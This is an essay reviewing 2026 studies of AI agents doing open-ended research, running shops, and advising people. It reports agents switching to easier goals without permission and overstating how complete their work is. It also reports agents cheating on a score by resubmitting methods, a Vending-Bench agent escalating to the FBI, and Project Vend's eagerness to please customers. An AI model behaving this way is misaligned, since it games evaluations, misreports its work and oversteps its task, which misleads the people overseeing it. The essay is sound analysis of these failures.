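In August 2026 TecnoAndroid, an Italian technology site, reported that AI cannot tell when to persist with a hypothesis and when to drop it. The article doesn't name the study it describes, but its description closely matches the summary of Kirgis and colleagues' work in R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment*, so the study is probably theirs. TecnoAndroid adds that later versions of the models will not fix the problem, but Kirgis and colleagues don't claim this. They call their evidence early and plan to test newer models.

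Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI system had written them. The graders may also have preferred their own approach to the question. Some of the core research team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace, and they disclose this as a possible bias. These are good reasons not to generalise far from the two scores, but they don't explain why an agent would stop exploring after five hours.

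### Stopping too early and too late

Larger studies have found similar behaviour. *Into the Unknown* (2026) gave nine agents open scientific problems with detailed instructions, no time limit and up to five retries. Every submission was incomplete or fell short of the scientists' standard. The researchers inspected the records of 64 of the 105 submissions and found that agents often treated a limited check as proof that they had finished the whole task, or ran fewer experiments or an easier comparison than the task required. EconoTimes' *Carnegie Mellon Researchers Find Integrity Problems in 114 AI Research Papers* gives a larger total of 135 papers, 114 of them with integrity defects.

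Changing the question can be good judgement. Klein's fire commander switched from fighting the fire to rescuing people when he saw smoke at the eaves. He switched to a more important goal, whereas these agents switched to an easier one, often without permission.

AI agents' work may also be sound but unoriginal. Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists’ outputs ‘less novel’ than human work* (2026) describes a study of 900 AI agents in 35 laboratories. Their research was rigorous but less novel than human work, and they still needed human guidance.

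In *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, Evans (2026) had 6,749 scientists rate ideas that models had generated from the scientists' own papers. No model spontaneously proposed a null hypothesis (the claim that an effect does not exist), while people did so more freely. Kirgis and colleagues' agents also started with positive claims and arrived at negative ones only after their experiments failed.

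Agents misjudge when to stop searching. *DoGBench* (2026) cites a test in which search agents answered before they had enough evidence in 76.5% of runs. *SciExplore* (2026) found that some agents gave up after a few searches and declared a task unsolvable.

In *DISCERN* (2026), the two tendencies appear in different models. On a set of counterfactual cases, the model Kimi submitted a hypothesis 92.3% of the time, while Astra never did. Withholding a hypothesis may have been right in those cases, but because Astra did so every time, the result does not show that it can distinguish sufficient evidence from insufficient evidence.

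One proposed remedy is to make agents record what they believe and why. *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (2026) presents a procedure in which an agent states its confidence in each hypothesis and ties every change to a piece of evidence. The record makes the reasoning easier to check. It also shows a possible problem, because the agent never overturned a hypothesis to which it had initially given more than a 70% chance. Its first guesses may have been good. But if it gave ten independent hypotheses an 80% chance each, all ten would be true only about 11% of the time, so a long enough record with no reversals would suggest that the agent was confirming what it already believed.

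### Research with a score to raise

Claude Opus 4.8, the model whose papers the graders rejected, did much better when it had a score to improve. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, used it to reduce ten faults in smaller language models, including deception and sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong). Five agents worked on each fault in parallel. Each agent proposed a training method, trained a smaller model for about 30 minutes, saw the score and tried again, for up to 48 hours.

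The score combined three to five tests of the same fault. For each test, the researchers calculated how much of the gap between the original model and a perfect result the method had closed. They then took the geometric mean of these percentages, so an agent couldn't do well by improving on only some of the tests. A method that closed 40%, 40% and 10% of three gaps would score about 25%. One that closed 45%, 45% and 0% would score zero, although the ordinary average is 30% in both cases.

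For comparison, 28 experienced safety researchers proposed 30 methods for seven of the faults, with up to eight hours for each. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching.

Chen and colleagues do not consider this a direct comparison, because the people submitted their ideas once and could not improve them after seeing a score. The agents' figure is also the best of roughly 150 scored methods, so luck inflates it. If 150 equally good methods had scores with random errors whose standard deviation was two points, the highest score would on average be about five points too high. Luck is unlikely to explain all of the agents' success, since their leading methods also beat the untrained models on tests the agents had never seen.

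The researchers started 30 runs from a human idea and let the agents choose their own direction in 30 others, and the two groups reached similar scores. When a score is available, an experienced researcher's sense of which idea is promising seems to add little. Human judgement still had some influence on every run, because all the agents first read the same survey of published research.

The score also makes it easier to abandon a poor approach. On two of the faults, the agents switched to another training method once it scored higher, a kind of change the detector agent failed to make. But people had chosen the faults and built the tests. Chen and colleagues point out that agents have nothing to optimise when a fault is new and nobody has written a test for it. The researchers also found agents cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same method to try to get a higher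 score by chance.

### What the laboratories report

In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development work, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised that work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. The rise is large enough to suggest a real change, but the exact percentage depends on which work those models classify as led by Claude. Evans found that automated evaluators agreed only weakly with experts about the quality of research ideas, which is a reason to use human raters as well.

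OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, also from September 2026, says that, by its own measurements, the company now has an "automated research intern", defined as a system that works under human direction on well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It adds that "people still set our research priorities". Help Net Security reported that people had to intervene in over half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours.

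These accounts are compatible with both sets of experiments. Laboratories have a lot of well-defined work, and an AI system could do much of it without being able to choose a good research question. Kirgis and colleagues accept that AI might speed up AI research considerably even if it remains poor at open-ended research.

### Shops run by agents

Profit is an obvious measure of a shop's success, but the manager still has to notice opportunities and refuse bad deals. Vending-Bench, a simulation published in 2025 by Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs, puts an AI agent in charge of a vending machine business with a starting balance of $500. The best model made more on average than a human tester, but even good models failed badly in some runs. In one, the agent wrongly assumed that a delivery had arrived, decided that the business had failed, and tried to report the continuing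 daily fee to the FBI.

Anthropic and Andon Labs also had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a real shop, called Project Vend, in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month in 2025. The shop lost money. When a customer offered $100 for six cans of a soft drink that cost about $15, the agent replied only that it would keep the request in mind. It also sold metal cubes at a loss and gave discounts to staff who asked for them. Anthropic suspected that training the model to be helpful had made it too willing to please customers. Maloo explained models' failures on KWBench in a similar way.

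In a later phase, which Anthropic described in December 2025, newer models had better tools and had to follow procedures such as checking the supplier's price before quoting their own. The shop then mostly stopped losing money. The agents still made odd decisions. For example, they were ready to agree a price for onions months in advance until someone pointed out that American law bans trading in onion futures. The models in these trials are now old, so the mistakes they made are more informative than how much profit they earned.

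### Judgement, memory, tools and authority

A failed project doesn't prove that the agent had poor judgement. The agent may have forgotten its instructions, lacked a tool or a fact, or had no authority to do the sensible thing. The best way to find out whether one of these caused the failure is to supply what was missing and see whether the agent still fails.

Memory explains only some of the failures. Backlund and Petersson found no clear link between when agents collapsed in Vending-Bench and when their context windows (the amount of text they can take in at once) filled up. In Kirgis and colleagues' study, the OpenClaw bug wiped the detector agent's working context 14 times and the persona agent's five times, but the two agents' papers had similar failings. The agents lost track of some instructions, such as the page limit, which both papers exceeded. The researchers blame the process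 that condenses earlier text to make room for more. This process could plausibly explain the overlong papers, but it is a less plausible explanation for rejecting an idea in the first few hours.

A lack of tools or money is an even weaker explanation. The two runs used $1,130 and $1,235 of the $3,000 budget, according to R&D World. The agents could also have started over with fresh copies of the model that had no record of the failed approaches, but they rarely did. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated the detector task with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own harness, it spent the whole $3,000 in just over two days, with almost 100 hours left. It found a better set of real data, but still ran weak experiments and contributed nothing new.

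The harness may still matter. Huxiu's *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026), a Chinese version of a report in *Nature*, says some experts think tighter controls would solve part of the problem. Procedures also helped the shop. But when the researchers asked Claude Fable 5 to improve their harness, it made sweeping changes based on a single example, much as the agents it was supposed to correct had done.

The agents may also have lacked context that the human authors picked up over months of discussion, such as which data other specialists would find convincing. Kirgis and colleagues deliberately gave the agents no hints about promising approaches. Repeating the test with the human authors' early notes would show how much that context mattered.

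The agents' limited authority better explains one part of the result. They had to produce a paper and could not report failure, and Kirgis and colleagues accept that this may have pushed the detector agent towards a negative finding. Designers can give a system the option to report failure. *SGHA* (Gharat and Komiyama, 2026) describes a system that searches published papers for unsolved research problems and can report that the evidence is too weak to propose any. It uses a small model and strict checks, though only AI judges have compared its proposals with those of other systems. The lack of such an option still doesn't explain why the detector agent ran out of ideas with 110 hours left.

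The early rejection of good ideas and the weak response to criticism therefore look most like failures of judgement. Kirgis and colleagues disagree among themselves about the cause, which could be a lack of creativity, faulty reasoning or getting stuck in an early view. More reasoning helped a little. Pilot runs without it produced worse writing and thinner literature reviews, but the main failures were the same with or without it.

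*Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) argues that working scientists routinely ask what the evidence would look like if they were wrong, and that AI agents do not reliably do this, which would be a failure of metacognition. But it also says that people need years of training to acquire the habit, so defenders of the recognition view can reply that agents may learn it in a similar way.

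### People who decide with AI advice

Most businesses use AI as an adviser and leave the decision to a person. In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (2023), Otis, Clarke and colleagues ran a field experiment with 640 small-business owners in Kenya, some of whom were given a GPT-4 adviser on WhatsApp. On average the adviser had no detectable effect on business performance. Owners who were already doing well improved by about 15%, while those who were doing badly did about 8% worse. An early version of the paper suggested that the weaker owners had asked about harder problems. They may also have been less able to tell which suggestions suited their business. A current model might give them better advice.

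Advice can also affect whether people decide at all. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments in which 3,132 participants were asked difficult questions that they could always decline to answer. According to IBM's *Why wrong AI advice makes people more certain*, the questions were about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform. The researchers chose them because the AI model nearly always got them wrong.

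*AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* (Constantin, 2026) gives the figures in the first two rows below. The figures for people paid to be accurate come from a Russian news report, *Советы ИИ сделали людей в три раза менее точными* (2026). The last column is based on the assumption that the accuracy figures are shares of all the questions.

| | Declined to answer | Answered correctly | Answered wrongly |
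|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 44% | 27% | 29% |
| With AI | 3% | 9% | 88% |
| With AI and money at stake | 8% | 16% | 76% |

If a right answer earned one point and a wrong answer lost one, people without AI would lose 2 points per 100 questions and people with AI would lose 79. AI users paid for accuracy would still lose 60. AI users were also far more confident than people without AI. The effect persisted when the advice appeared without anyone asking for it.

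These figures do not measure how much harm AI advice does in ordinary use, when much of it is right. Nor do they explain why people stopped saying "I don't know". Marcoccia and colleagues suggest that AI lowers the level of confidence people need before they answer. But people may have kept the same standard and wrongly believed that the AI was reliable. Someone who thinks an adviser is right 80% of the time has a good reason to answer. Telling participants beforehand how badly the model does on such questions would help to distinguish the two explanations. If most of them went back to declining, their standard had probably not changed and they had only misjudged the AI.

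In an organisation, the person who decides may never see the doubts that others had. Hill (2026), in *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments*, calls the gradual loss of such doubts "qualification attrition". A planner might write that plan A works only if refrigeration holds. An AI summary could keep the condition, an official could cut it from a one-page briefing, and the minister could approve the plan without knowing about it, even if everyone did their own part competently. Hill offers a theory and no data, but a ministry could check for the problem by asking the minister, before she signs, what would make the plan fail.
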